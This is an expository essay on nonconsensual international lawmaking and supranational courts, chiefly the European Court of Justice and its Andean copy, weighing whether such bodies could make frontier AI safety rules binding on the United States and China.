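# Whether supranational bodies can make AI safety rules binding without member states' agreement

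## What it means to bind a state without its agreement

International law has no world legislature or police force. States make most of it by treaty. They negotiate and sign a text, then ratify it, which means formally accepting it as law. A state that does not ratify a treaty is not bound by it. But some international organisations and courts, usually called supranational bodies, can take decisions that bind member states which disagree. The European Union (EU) is the best-known example. Whether any such body could impose safety rules on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a practical question, because only a few companies build those systems, most of them in the United States and China. If either government declined to join a treaty, it would fail to cover much of what it was meant to regulate.

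The default rule, set out in Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that a treaty gives a state that is not a party neither duties nor rights unless that state agrees. Under the same convention, when a treaty is amended, a party that does not join the amending agreement keeps its old obligations. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, describes the standing of consent as quasi-constitutional. Her exceptions are the rules of the United Nations (UN) Charter, decisions of the UN Security Council, customary law (rules that grow out of the general practice of states) and *jus cogens*, the small set of norms from which no state may exempt itself.

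Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, argued that the exceptions had been spreading for a quarter of a century. By nonconsensual lawmaking he means the creation of a legal obligation that binds a member of a treaty or organisation even though that state has not ratified the obligation or otherwise accepted it. He concentrates on three forms:

- Delegated legislation. States give an organisation, or a small group of states, the power to make rules that bind the other members automatically. EU directives work this way.
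- Amendment by majority. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), certain amendments bind every member, dissenters included, once three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the voting power approve them.
- Expansive court rulings. A tribunal reads a treaty so broadly that it changes the bargain the states struck.

In Helfer's view, ordinary gap-filling by judges does not count as the last of these, since it usually matches what states expected. His clearest example of what does count is rulings on reservations, the declarations that let a state ratify a treaty while refusing part of it. Several human rights tribunals have struck out a reservation as invalid and then held the state to the provision it had refused. In 1989 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and held, over the objections of the United States, that a non-binding declaration of rights had become binding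 through the charter of the Organization of American States.

### Joining a body and agreeing to what it later decides

One objection to the word "nonconsensual" is that every state that loses a vote at the IMF chose to join it. Helfer takes this argument from the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who set it out without necessarily endorsing it. On this argument, a state may not foresee each decision of the body it joins, but it knowingly enters a process that will change its obligations over time. Against this, Helfer cites Christian Tomuschat, who wrote a 1993 study of obligations that arise for states against their will. Tomuschat called anticipatory consent to majority amendments a "pure legal fiction". In his view, a state that accepts a voting procedure has not accepted the substance of whatever the vote produces.

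Helfer's own answer is more practical. A state can often refuse to comply even after it has joined, because international law lacks domestic law's means of coercion. Complying with a new obligation that it never accepted intrudes more on its sovereignty, so the state is more likely to refuse, whether or not it once endorsed the procedure. Helfer also does not think that a state consents simply by staying in, because leaving is often impractical and a state that leaves is still responsible for breaches it committed before its withdrawal took effect.

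Much of this dispute is about which kind of consent is meant. Specific consent is a state's acceptance of one particular rule, for example by ratifying a treaty that contains it. General consent is its earlier acceptance of a body or procedure that may later make rules the state has not seen. Both sides can agree that a state outvoted at the IMF gave general consent but withheld specific consent. A body that can bind objectors normally has that power because states earlier granted it. For AI, the question is therefore whether the United States and China have already given general consent wide enough to cover safety rules and, if not, what would induce them to give it.

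Between a rule that a state has ratified and a rule that arrives over its protest there are intermediate arrangements. In rough order of how little say they leave the objecting state, they are:

- Specific consent. The rule binds only the states that ratify it.
- Opt-out. The rule takes effect for every member after a set time, except for those that give notice of objection. Silence counts as acceptance.
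- Majority vote. The rule binds all members, including those that voted against it.
- Decision by an independent organ. Judges or officials who take no instructions from governments make the rule, and no government votes on it.
- Pressure on non-members. An organisation or a large market makes the rule a price of entry. An outsider remains legally free to refuse and pays for refusing.

The last item fits the list less well because it leaves the state's legal consent intact. The EU required Eastern European candidates to ratify certain treaties and denounce others before they could join, and Helfer classes this as consensual because each candidate followed its own domestic procedures. It still belongs on the scale, because a government facing the loss of a major market may have less real choice than one that has been outvoted.

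### Participation and compliance

Helfer describes two weaknesses of treaty law and a tension between them, since reducing one can worsen the other. The participation deficit arises when states whose conduct matters decline to join a treaty and so aren't bound by it. His example is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which he thought had little hope of slowing climate change unless all the major emitters joined. The compliance deficit is the gap between what the law requires of states and what they do. A rule that binds objectors immediately closes the participation deficit, but it also applies to the states that least want to follow it.

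Helfer describes several ways an objecting state can respond. It can try to renegotiate, but a lone dissenter rarely gets enough votes. It can invoke an escape clause, if the treaty has one that applies. It can withdraw, though he finds it hard to imagine a state leaving the World Trade Organization (WTO) over an unfavourable ruling. Quietly breaking the rule is often easier than any of these, because breaches are hard to detect and sanctions are uncertain.

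The prospect of being bound by rules they haven't agreed to also leads states to hold back from joining or to demand concessions first. Human rights treaties show what those concessions can look like. States can ratify most of these treaties without accepting the jurisdiction of the body that hears complaints, most of those bodies issue only non-binding decisions, and states control the election and funding of their members. A body may therefore have the formal power to bind objecting states but few means of enforcing its decisions.

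Helfer mainly argues that binding states over their objections does not always reduce compliance. The effect depends on what he calls problem structure: how many states are involved, what each gains or loses, and what each expects the others to do.

Suppose states A and B belong to an organisation that has adopted a rule by majority vote, with A in favour and B against. In one version, the rule sets a common format for accident reports. A wanted this format and B wanted another, but both lose if their systems cannot read each other's reports. In the other version, the rule requires restraint. Each state that holds back adds 3 to both states' payoffs, but holding back also lowers its own payoff, by 4 for A and by 7 for B. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

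| What the two states do | Common format | Costly restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rule | 4, 2 | 2, −1 |
| Only A follows it | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| Only B follows it | 0, 0 | 3, −4 |
| Neither follows it (in the format case, both use B's format) | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

In the format case, B lost the vote but complies anyway, because once A has adopted the new format, B gets 2 by following and nothing by holding out. Nobody needs to inspect or punish B. Helfer gives radio frequencies and air traffic procedures as real examples, with very high rates of participation and compliance.

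If A complies with the restraint rule, B gets −1 by complying too and 3 by ignoring it, so B gains 4 by ignoring it. If A ignores the rule, B gets −4 by complying and 0 by ignoring it, which is again a gain of 4. The vote does not change these payoffs, so B will comply only if somebody imposes a loss for breaking the rule. If *p* is the chance of detection and *L* the loss that follows, B complies only when *p* × *L* is greater than 4. If half of all breaches are detected, *L* must exceed 8, which is more than the whole benefit of 6 that B receives when both states comply.

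The restraint case resembles the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would gain from mutual restraint. In the textbook version, the players are alike, so both would vote for the rule. A state that votes against it is more likely to resemble B, which would lose even if everyone complied fully.

Helfer places global warming in the Prisoners' Dilemma class. Between the two extremes he puts the Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a single defector spoils the result, so each state mainly wants assurance that the others will cooperate. A rule that binds everyone at once provides that assurance, and both deficits shrink together. Helfer uses the Stag Hunt to explain the broad compliance he saw with the Security Council's 2001 order to freeze terrorist funds, though he admits that continuing attacks raise doubts about whether the model fits.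 Where the incentives are unfavourable, he looks for help from outside the rule itself, such as benefits reserved for members that comply (access to trade, for example), pressure from powerful states, or the slower influence of peers and habit.

### Whether consent is worth what it costs

In the restraint example, the states' joint payoff rises from 0 to 1 if both hold back, but B loses and would veto the rule if it could. Guzman (2012) builds his argument in *Against Consent* on cases like this. Economists call a change that increases the total a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, and a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. Requiring consent allows only Pareto improvements, so it protects the status quo even from changes that would benefit states as a group.

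In principle A can buy B's agreement. A payment of 1.5 would leave each of them 0.5 better off than before, if both kept to the deal. Guzman's real example is the WTO agreement on intellectual property. Repeated attempts at stronger protection failed until rich countries linked the subject to trade, after which poorer countries signed. He also gives a less flattering explanation, that the new WTO was about to replace the old trading system and poorer countries had to accept the intellectual property rules or lose their place in world trade. Such bargains become harder as the number of parties grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original trade agreement after the Second World War, and the WTO began in 1995 with 128 members.

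Guzman responds to the usual defences of consent. To the claim that consent improves compliance, he replies that it is a poor guide to how a state will behave, again citing the intellectual property agreement, which many states signed but have complied with badly. He also argues that a rule can be worth keeping despite imperfect compliance, as the ban on war crimes is even if it only reduces their number. To the claim that consent makes law legitimate, he replies that most people would think a national parliament illegitimate if every law needed unanimity. The defence he takes most seriously is that consent keeps out harmful rules, which he accepts, but he adds that it also keeps out many useful ones.

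He wants states to give more weight to the non-binding norms that tribunals and international organisations produce, which is a much milder remedy than his title suggests. He does not propose a global legislature. He treats the EU as an exception because its members built political processes for deciding without unanimity.

Defenders of consent reply that a veto matters most to states with little other power. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, argues that states disagree reasonably and persistently about what the law should be, and that requiring the consent of democratic states gives their peoples an equal voice. Pavel quotes her as saying that consent lets small and weak states resist domination by large ones. The legal scholar Nico Krisch fears, according to a published *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, that a shift from consent-based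 law to informal institutions produces more hierarchical government that caters to a few powerful states. Pavel is not persuaded that unlimited consent protects any state's sovereignty. She argues that a state's independence depends on other states respecting it, and that those states would also be free to refuse any rule.

The reply is persuasive for a small state facing a coalition of large ones. It is less so for AI, where safety rules most need to bind the world's two most powerful governments. A consent requirement protects those governments at least as well as any other, and leaves weaker states to live with the results of AI development they do not control. Besson's argument also applies only to democracies, so it would support an American right to refuse more readily than a Chinese one.

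### How much authority international organisations have

Two research projects have tried to measure how far states have given up control. In *International Authority*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) scored 76 organisations for each year from 1950 to 2010. They define authority as the power to make collective decisions that others recognise an obligation to obey, and they measure two parts of it, pooling and delegation. States pool authority when they give up their national vetoes and make decisions collectively. They delegate authority when they grant it to a body that is not made up of states, such as an independent secretariat. The scores cover both in six areas: policy making, constitutional reform, the budget, financial non-compliance, the admission of members and their suspension. Under this definition, an organisation can have authority over a state that remains free to leave.

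Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021), in *The International Authority Database*, covered fewer organisations (34, with more than 200 internal bodies) over a longer period (1920 to 2013). They coded seven policy functions, including agenda setting, dispute settlement, monitoring and enforcement. They find that authority has grown over time, but that the average organisation exercises substantial authority over only a few of these functions. Authority is highest in setting agendas and settling disputes between states, and relatively weak in monitoring and enforcement. In most organisations, states remain largely in control of policy making.

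Neither measure counts binding majority votes, but the second set of findings suggests that strong powers to bind dissenters are uncommon. Zürn and colleagues describe the EU as having substantial influence over its members and the Bank for International Settlements as barely constraining them. The weakness in enforcement is at least as discouraging for anyone hoping to restrain a state like B in the example above.

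### Whom AI safety rules would have to bind

Supranational bodies have so far produced mostly advice on AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) collects 13 documents that the EU, the UN, the Council of Europe and similar bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. The EU's AI Act is the only regulation among them. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, issued a recommendation on AI ethics that 193 countries support but that binds none of them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024, but no signatory had ratified it by March 2026.

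Safety rules for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, would have to change the behaviour of a few American and Chinese companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Golpayegani and colleagues note that most international law applies to governments rather than directly to companies, and that EU regulations are unusual in binding private firms without further national legislation. A global body's rule would ordinarily reach an American developer only after the United States had put it into domestic law and an American agency had enforced it. Any new international AI body would depend on those two steps and their Chinese equivalents.

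Whether an outvoted government complies also depends on the kind of rule. A shared format for reporting AI accidents looks like the coordination problem, so the government might well go along with it. A limit on training more capable models looks much more like restraint against a government's own interests, at least if that government expects to gain by being ahead. Coercion by powerful states is the least promising here of the outside pressures that Helfer relies on in such cases, because it works best against weak states.

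Whether a rule is legally binding is therefore a separate question from whether states obey it. The prohibition of war crimes binds every belligerent, yet Guzman doubts that one could find a major conflict without violations. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, issues recommendations that are not legally binding and publishes a blacklist of countries that ignore them. Helfer reports that banks and rating agencies react to the list, and that listed countries have overhauled their laws to get off it. An AI safety standard could in principle spread in the same way, provided that its supporters could withhold something that the United States, China and their developers needed.

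## The European Court of Justice and the supremacy of European law

In 1957 six states signed the treaty that created the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, and gave the European Court of Justice the job of interpreting it. By 1964 the Court had added two doctrines that the treaty did not spell out. Direct effect means that people and firms can rely on a provision of European law in their national courts. Supremacy means that European law prevails over conflicting national law. Several member governments argued against these doctrines in court and lost, so both fit Helfer's category of expansive rulings that change what the states agreed to.

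### Van Gend en Loos and direct effect

In September 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported ureaformaldehyde, a chemical used in glue, from West Germany. Dutch customs charged 8 per cent duty. The company objected that the rate had been 3 per cent when the treaty took effect on 1 January 1958, and that Article 12 forbade members to raise customs duties on trade with each other. The authorities replied that the product had previously fallen under the 10 per cent rate for glue, so the duty had gone down. The dispute reached the Tariefcommissie, the final Dutch tribunal for such cases, which asked the Court whether a private company could rely on Article 12.

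Half of the Community's members argued that individuals could not rely on Article 12 of the treaty in national courts. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) sets out their arguments. The Dutch government argued that the treaty was no different from an ordinary one on this point. It said that only another member state or the Commission, the Community's executive, could take a state to the Court for a breach, and that a contrary ruling might make states less willing to cooperate in future. Belgium argued that the matter was a question of Dutch constitutional law, which only Dutch judges could decide. Germany argued that a German law setting a customs duty in breach of Article 12 would still be valid in Germany. The Court's Advocate General, an official who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide, also advised that Article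 12 placed an obligation only on states.

The Court rejected these arguments. It reasoned that a common market directly concerns the people who trade in it, that the treaty's preamble refers to peoples as well as governments, and that the treaty set up institutions whose powers affect citizens. The treaty also let national judges refer questions to the Court, which the Court took as confirmation that states had accepted their nationals' right to invoke Community law before those judges. It concluded that the Community was "a new legal order of international law" for which states had limited their sovereign rights, though only in limited fields. Article 12 was particularly well suited to direct effect because it was a clear, unconditional prohibition that needed no national legislation. The Court also reasoned that if only the Commission and other states could enforce the article, they might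 act too late, whereas individuals protecting their own rights would provide an additional check.

The judges drew a large conclusion from the limited evidence of the reference procedure. The states had given general consent to a court that would interpret the treaty, and the judges inferred that the states had also accepted private enforcement, even though three of the six governments had just denied it. The Commission argued for direct effect even though it thought the company was wrong about the old rate, so it evidently cared more about the principle than about this customs duty.

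### Costa, Simmenthal and supremacy

Direct effect did not settle what a judge should do when a parliament later passes a law that contradicts the treaty. Italy nationalised its electricity industry in 1962. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the affected companies, disputed a bill from the new national electricity board, ENEL, and claimed that the nationalisation law infringed four articles of the treaty. The Italian government told the Court that the Milan judge hearing the case had to apply Italian law and that his questions to the Court were "absolutely inadmissible". Italy's Constitutional Court had taken a similar view in March 1964, because the treaty had entered Italian law through an ordinary statute, which a later statute could override.

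The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964) gives several reasons for the opposite conclusion:

- The states had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it, which permanently limited their own.
- They had accepted its law on a basis of reciprocity, so no state could put a later law of its own first.
- If states could do so, Community law would have different force in different countries.
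- The treaty contained procedures for requesting exemptions, which would be pointless if a state could exempt itself by passing a law.
- Article 189 made Community regulations binding and directly applicable in every member state.

The last reason is weaker than it looks, because Costa relied on articles of the treaty, not on a regulation. Reciprocity is a better argument, because each government had opened its market in return for the others' promise to do the same. If one government could exempt itself by passing a national law, the others would have opened their markets without getting the access they were promised.

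The Court held that domestic law could not override the treaty "however framed", wording wide enough to include constitutions. Italy lost little in practice, which probably made the principle easier to accept. The judges read the article on foreign businesses as forbidding only new rules that treated foreign businesses worse than Italian ones, and ENEL survived. *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) counts the case among the milestones of the Court's early work, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes supremacy as a cornerstone of EU law even though the treaties do not contain it.

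In *Simmenthal* (1978) the Court told national judges how to apply the doctrine. An Italian meat importer had paid border health inspection fees that the Court had already treated as unlawful charges on trade. When an Italian judge ordered a refund, the tax authorities objected that only the Constitutional Court could set aside the statute imposing the fees. The Court answered that every national judge must immediately disregard a national law that conflicts with European law, even a newer one, without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to act.

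### How the preliminary reference makes defiance costly

All three cases reached Luxembourg through the preliminary reference, which works as follows:

1. A person or company sues in a national court, often against a public authority, and argues that a national measure breaches European law.
2. If the outcome depends on what European law means, the judge suspends the case and sends questions to the Court. Most judges may choose whether to ask, but a court whose decision nobody can appeal must normally do so.
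3. The parties, the Commission and any interested government submit their views. The Court then interprets European law, but it does not establish the facts or annul the national measure. If the judge has asked whether a national law is valid, the Court can extract the question of interpretation and answer that, as it did in *Costa*.
4. The national judge resumes the case and applies the answer, if necessary against that judge's own government.

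A government that ignores an ordinary international judgment mostly offends other governments. To ignore a ruling made after a preliminary reference, it would have to disobey its own judge, in a case that one of its citizens or companies may have brought. This is hard to do quietly, and it gives people reason to wonder which other court orders the government will ignore. The government also cannot stop such cases through diplomacy, as it might persuade another state not to sue. Regional courts in the Andes and Africa have since copied the procedure.

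The EU also punishes states directly. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rule of law* (2025), the Commission or another member state can ask the Court to declare that a state has broken EU law, and the state must then comply without delay. If it does not, the Commission can ask the Court to fine it. Under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the fine can be a lump sum, a recurring payment or both. Member states added this power in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, and the Court first used it in 2000, when it fined Greece €20,000 a day over a waste dump in Crete. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disregarding a judgment on asylum.

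If a state refuses to pay a fine, the Commission can deduct the money from EU funds the state would otherwise receive. State B in the earlier restraint example complied only when *p* × *L* exceeded 4. Private litigants raise *p*, because many more people are looking for breaches, and fines raise *L*.

### Why governments put up with it

In *Europe Before the Court* (1993), Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli argued that this system grew because it served the people involved in it. Litigants gained a way to attack national laws, lawyers gained work, and judges gained influence, while technical legal language hid the political stakes. Joseph Weiler stressed that the system let ordinary national judges set aside statutes, a power that many countries reserved for their highest court or did not allow at all. Karen Alter added rivalry between courts as an explanation. A lower judge who disliked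 a superior court's case law could go around it by asking the European Court of Justice for a ruling, so lower courts had more reason than supreme courts to welcome the supremacy doctrine.

Geoffrey Garrett and Andrew Moravcsik give governments the leading role. Garrett argues that states trading under an incomplete agreement benefit from a court that identifies cheating, and that the Court avoids rulings powerful members would refuse to accept. Moravcsik argues that governments delegate powers so that their promises to one another are credible. Neither expects the Court to move far from what the main governments want.

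The founding cases favour the first account. Three governments opposed direct effect in 1963, Italy opposed the reference in 1964, and all of them lost. The historian Morten Rasmussen later found in the archives that the Commission's legal service and associations of European lawyers had promoted the new doctrine. A lawyer, Gian Galeazzo Stendardi, also devised Costa's case. Alter's version also explains why France's highest administrative court refused to put the treaty above later statutes until 1989, long after lower courts elsewhere had begun to do so.

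Governments left these rulings in place, but that is poor evidence that they approved of them. Changing the treaty requires every member state's agreement, so a single state that likes a ruling can protect it even when the others dislike it. Member states have occasionally all agreed to limit a ruling. After the Court's 1990 *Barber* judgment on equal pensions threatened employers with large back payments, they attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited how far back the judgment applied.

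Statistical studies disagree about how far the Court defers to governments. Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla (2008) studied rulings from 1987 to 1997 and found that the Court was more likely to side with a government when more of the other governments had supported it in their submissions. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell (2012) re-examined the same data and concluded that governments could almost never credibly threaten to reverse a ruling, and that the Court often decided against them.

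The evidence suggests that judges, lawyers and Commission officials created the doctrines and that governments could do little to undo them. The government-centred account is more useful for explaining why governments stayed and mostly obeyed. They valued the common market and wanted the other members to keep to its rules.

### Resistance from national constitutional courts

The longest dispute began when a German company forfeited a deposit under Community rules after failing to export maize meal. The company claimed that the forfeiture violated its rights under the German constitution. In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), the Court held that national constitutional rights could not affect the validity of a Community measure. But according to CVCE's *Supremacy*, the Court also held that respect for fundamental rights was among the general principles of law it protected.

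In its 1974 *Solange* ("so long as") ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court claimed the right to review Community measures so long as the Community had no catalogue of fundamental rights comparable to Germany's. In 1986 it said it would not carry out such reviews so long as the European Court generally protected those rights. German resistance had helped push the European Court to develop its own protection of rights, which it later applied to UN sanctions in its *Kadi* judgment.

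In 1993 the German court also claimed the power to decide whether European institutions had acted beyond their competences, or *ultra vires*. It first used this power against the European Court on 5 May 2020, in a case about the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. The European Court had upheld the programme in 2018, but the German judges found its reasoning incomprehensible and refused to follow the ruling. They said Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed within three months that it had weighed the programme's wider economic effects. The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government had formally affirmed the supremacy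 of European law. The German ruling still gave other national courts an example to cite.

Poland's resistance went further because the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, had, as Newsday reported, established political control over the Constitutional Tribunal and the Supreme Court. In July 2021 the tribunal refused to recognise the European Court's interim orders on the Polish judiciary. In October it ruled that parts of the EU treaties, as the European Court interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution.

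That same month the European Court fined Poland €1 million a day for continuing to operate a disciplinary chamber for judges despite an interim order. It halved the rate in 2023 after Poland changed its law, and the fine ended that June. The Commission deducted this fine and a separate one over a coal mine from Poland's EU funds, and was also withholding far larger payments. Poland made concessions under this financial pressure, but the broader reversal came only after voters replaced the government in October 2023.

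On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on two decisions that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had made in 2021. It held that national courts cannot decide the limits of the EU's powers for themselves and must refer any doubts to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. It also held that Poland could not use its constitutional identity to escape values such as the rule of law, since it had joined the EU freely. The Court found serious irregularities in the appointment of three of the tribunal's judges and its former president, and concluded that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court.

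Polish critics read the judgment as a seizure of power. A former prime minister from Law and Justice called it a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland (2025), and an opinion article, Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025), argued that the Court had claimed final authority over matters that states never transferred to the EU. Jaraczewski and Pech (2026), in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, questioned it from the other side, asking whether the Court should have treated the tribunal's output as court rulings at all. The Polish critics have a point, because the Court was judging the limits of its own authority and the states had never explicitly agreed that it should have the last word on them. But if each of 27 constitutional courts could set those limits, EU law would soon differ from country to country.

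Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has continued to resist the European Court. After Polish authorities refused to register the marriage of a same-sex couple who had married in Berlin in 2018, the European Court ruled in November 2025 that member states must recognise same-sex marriages lawfully concluded elsewhere in the EU. Bianet's *Polonya Anayasa Mahkemesi eşcinsel evliliklerin tanınmasını engelledi* reports that Poland's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling in March 2026 and that Warsaw registered a foreign same-sex marriage for the first time on 14 May. On 28 July the tribunal struck down the regulation that adapted the official forms. According to Lesser (2026), in *LGBTQI+ in Polen*, the government disregarded that decision and called the tribunal illegal.

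On 10 September Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that no Polish court has to follow the European Court's interpretation on judicial appointments (Mokrzanowska, 2026, *TK uderzył w kompetencje TSUE. „Żaden polski sąd nie jest związany”*). By November the government was refusing to publish 85 of the tribunal's rulings, and the president was refusing to swear in five of the judges whom parliament had elected to it. Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) describes a Supreme Court resolution that took the president's side on both points. The justice minister called the resolution invalid. A Polish judge who wants to apply European law therefore has the government's support but faces opposition from two of the country's highest courts.

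Hungary has found less conspicuous ways to weaken the Court's rulings. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes a series of cases about foreigners whom the security services consider dangerous. She works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the rights group that litigated the cases, so her account represents one side. The European Court held in 2022 and 2024 that the authorities must tell such people at least the essence of the case against them. In another case, the immigration office ended the reference to the European Court by withdrawing the challenged decision. It then adopted a similar one, and the judge who had made the reference no longer had the case. In 2025 Hungary's supreme court, whose "uniformity decisions" bind all lower courts, summarised the European ruling correctly but set up a different procedure, in which a prosecutor would inspect the secret file and the foreigner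 would still learn nothing. Under *Simmenthal* a Hungarian judge should ignore that decision, but Hungarian law forbids judges to do so.

### What a court of this kind could do for AI

A court can enforce and extend AI safety rules only if a legal text already contains a provision it can apply. *Costa* indicates fairly precisely what kind of provision that must be. The European Court of Justice held that individuals gained no rights from a state's duty to consult the Commission about a risky law or to notify it of planned subsidies. They did gain rights from flat prohibitions, and from a clause that required a state to hold back a planned subsidy until the review was over. By analogy, private parties could not enforce a treaty that merely required governments to report large training runs, but they might be able to enforce a ban on releasing a frontier AI model before an agreed review had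 ended.

Someone would also have to bring a case. Van Gend en Loos sued to get its money back, but people whom an unsafe model might harm often cannot show a loss until the harm has happened. Rival developers that had paid to comply would have a stronger motive to sue. Developers could also use the procedure to challenge the rules, as Costa challenged a nationalisation, so private enforcement would not always favour safety.

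Courts are also slow and cannot choose which issues come before them. Although the facts of its case were simple, Van Gend en Loos waited almost two and a half years from import to judgment, whereas leading AI developers release new models several times a year. Judges could decide whether a company had carried out a required test, but they lack both the mandate and the expertise to write the test protocol or set the capability threshold that triggers it. The EU leaves those tasks to laws passed by qualified majority and to the Commission's delegated acts.

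The larger obstacle is that neither the United States nor China has national judges who would do what the Tariefcommissie did. In American law a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, a position Italy defended unsuccessfully in 1964. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, did not bind state courts unless Congress had legislated to give it effect. Chinese courts cannot strike down national legislation and operate under the leadership of the Communist Party. No international body pays either country enough for deductions to put much pressure on it. However, American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU already come under EU law, and a dispute about what that law requires of them can end up before the European Court of Justice whether or not their governments agree.

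## Regional courts copied from Europe in the Andes and Africa

The European Court of Justice had wealthy, democratic member states, independent national judges and a large common market. It is hard to tell from Europe alone which of these the court needed. Governments in other regions have since copied its design under much less favourable conditions. *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts* (Alter, Helfer and Madsen, 2016) counts nearly two dozen international courts and finds that they vary widely in how active and influential they are. Four of the copies, one in the Andes and three in Africa, are especially informative because each ruled against a member government that then fought back.

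### A checklist drawn from Europe

Helfer and Slaughter (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Effective Supranational Adjudication*, tried to work out what made the European model succeed. By supranational adjudication they mean cases that private parties bring against governments or against each other, so private access is part of their definition. They call a court effective if it can get its judgments obeyed by persuading domestic institutions, such as courts and agencies, to use their own power on its behalf. From the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights they drew 13 factors:

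- Four that the founding states control: who the judges are, the court's caseload and resources, its ability to establish facts independently, and whether its treaty and judgments count as binding law.
- Six that the judges control: awareness of their audience, independence from political interests, gradual development of the law, the quality of their reasoning, dialogue with other courts, and the form of their opinions.
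- Three that are often beyond anyone's control: the nature of the violations, the presence of autonomous domestic institutions committed to the rule of law, and how alike the member states are in culture and politics.

The last group matters most for the courts copied from Europe. Helfer and Slaughter observed that the European Court of Human Rights dealt mostly with minor and unintentional breaches, and was nearly powerless against the Greek military dictatorship, which left the human rights convention in 1970. They thought that autonomous domestic institutions might be necessary for an international court to be fully effective. But they added that a single agency or court in an otherwise corrupt or oppressive state might side with an international court for its own reasons.

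They also acknowledged that they had studied only two courts, both successful, and had not tested the list. A factor that both courts shared may have had nothing to do with their success, and researchers could learn which factors matter only by studying courts that lacked some of them.

### The Andean Tribunal and its one subject

The Andean Pact was a regional economic bloc founded in 1969. By the late 1970s its members were Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela. In 1979 they agreed to create a tribunal with the European court's main powers, including preliminary references from national judges. The tribunal began work in 1984 and soon announced the doctrines of direct effect and supremacy, citing the European judgments. It received only 32 references in its first decade.

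The Andean tribunal had become the third most active international court in the world by the time Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich studied it in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication* (2009). They coded its published preliminary rulings up to the end of 2007 and interviewed more than forty officials, judges and lawyers. Of the 1,338 rulings, 1,303 (97 per cent) concerned intellectual property, mostly trademarks. Only 35 concerned anything else, although Andean law also covers customs, taxes, competition and insurance.

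The growth began in the trademark and patent offices. Andean governments created or rebuilt them in the 1990s, partly under pressure from the World Bank and the IMF, which also helped fund them. Several earned their own income from registration fees, which gave them some protection from politicians. Because they all applied the same regional rules, their staff consulted one another, and the offices later helped revise those rules. When an office granted or refused a registration, the losing company could appeal to a national court, which would ask the tribunal what Andean law meant. About 96 per cent of the preliminary rulings started this way.

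The highest national courts at first ignored their duty to refer cases, and intellectual property lawyers had to lobby them or complain to the General Secretariat, the bloc's executive body. Peru's Supreme Court made its first reference only in 2005, after the secretariat had twice found Peru in breach. Colombian courts made nearly two-thirds of all references, while courts in Bolivia and Venezuela together made three.

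A dispute over Viagra tested whether the system could withstand pressure from a government and a large foreign company. Andean law did not allow a second patent on a known drug for a new use. Peru's government issued a decree allowing such patents, and in January 1999 the Peruvian agency, INDECOPI, granted Pfizer one on Viagra. Local makers of generic drugs complained to the secretariat, which took Peru to the tribunal and won in September 2001. INDECOPI revoked the patent a few months later. The government never repealed its decree, but it did not press the agency to apply it. Agencies in Venezuela and Ecuador also reversed their decisions on Viagra after further rulings. Helfer and colleagues point out that a president who wanted to defy the tribunal would have had to interfere with the settled procedures of his own agency.

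The tribunal had less success when it ruled against Colombia in 2005. Colombia had given drug companies up to five years' exclusive control over the test data they submit for a new medicine, as the United States was demanding in trade negotiations. The tribunal held that Andean law did not permit this. Colombian officials told the researchers they never considered ignoring the ruling and looked only for lawful ways around it. In April 2006 Colombia, Ecuador and Peru adopted a new regional law that allowed such exclusivity. Bolivia and Venezuela could not vote because they had not paid their membership dues. Two weeks later Venezuela left the bloc, and President Hugo Chávez blamed the other members' trade agreements with the United States. The agencies that had supported the tribunal over Viagra had no part in this dispute. Health ministries handled it, and they had never worked with the tribunal.

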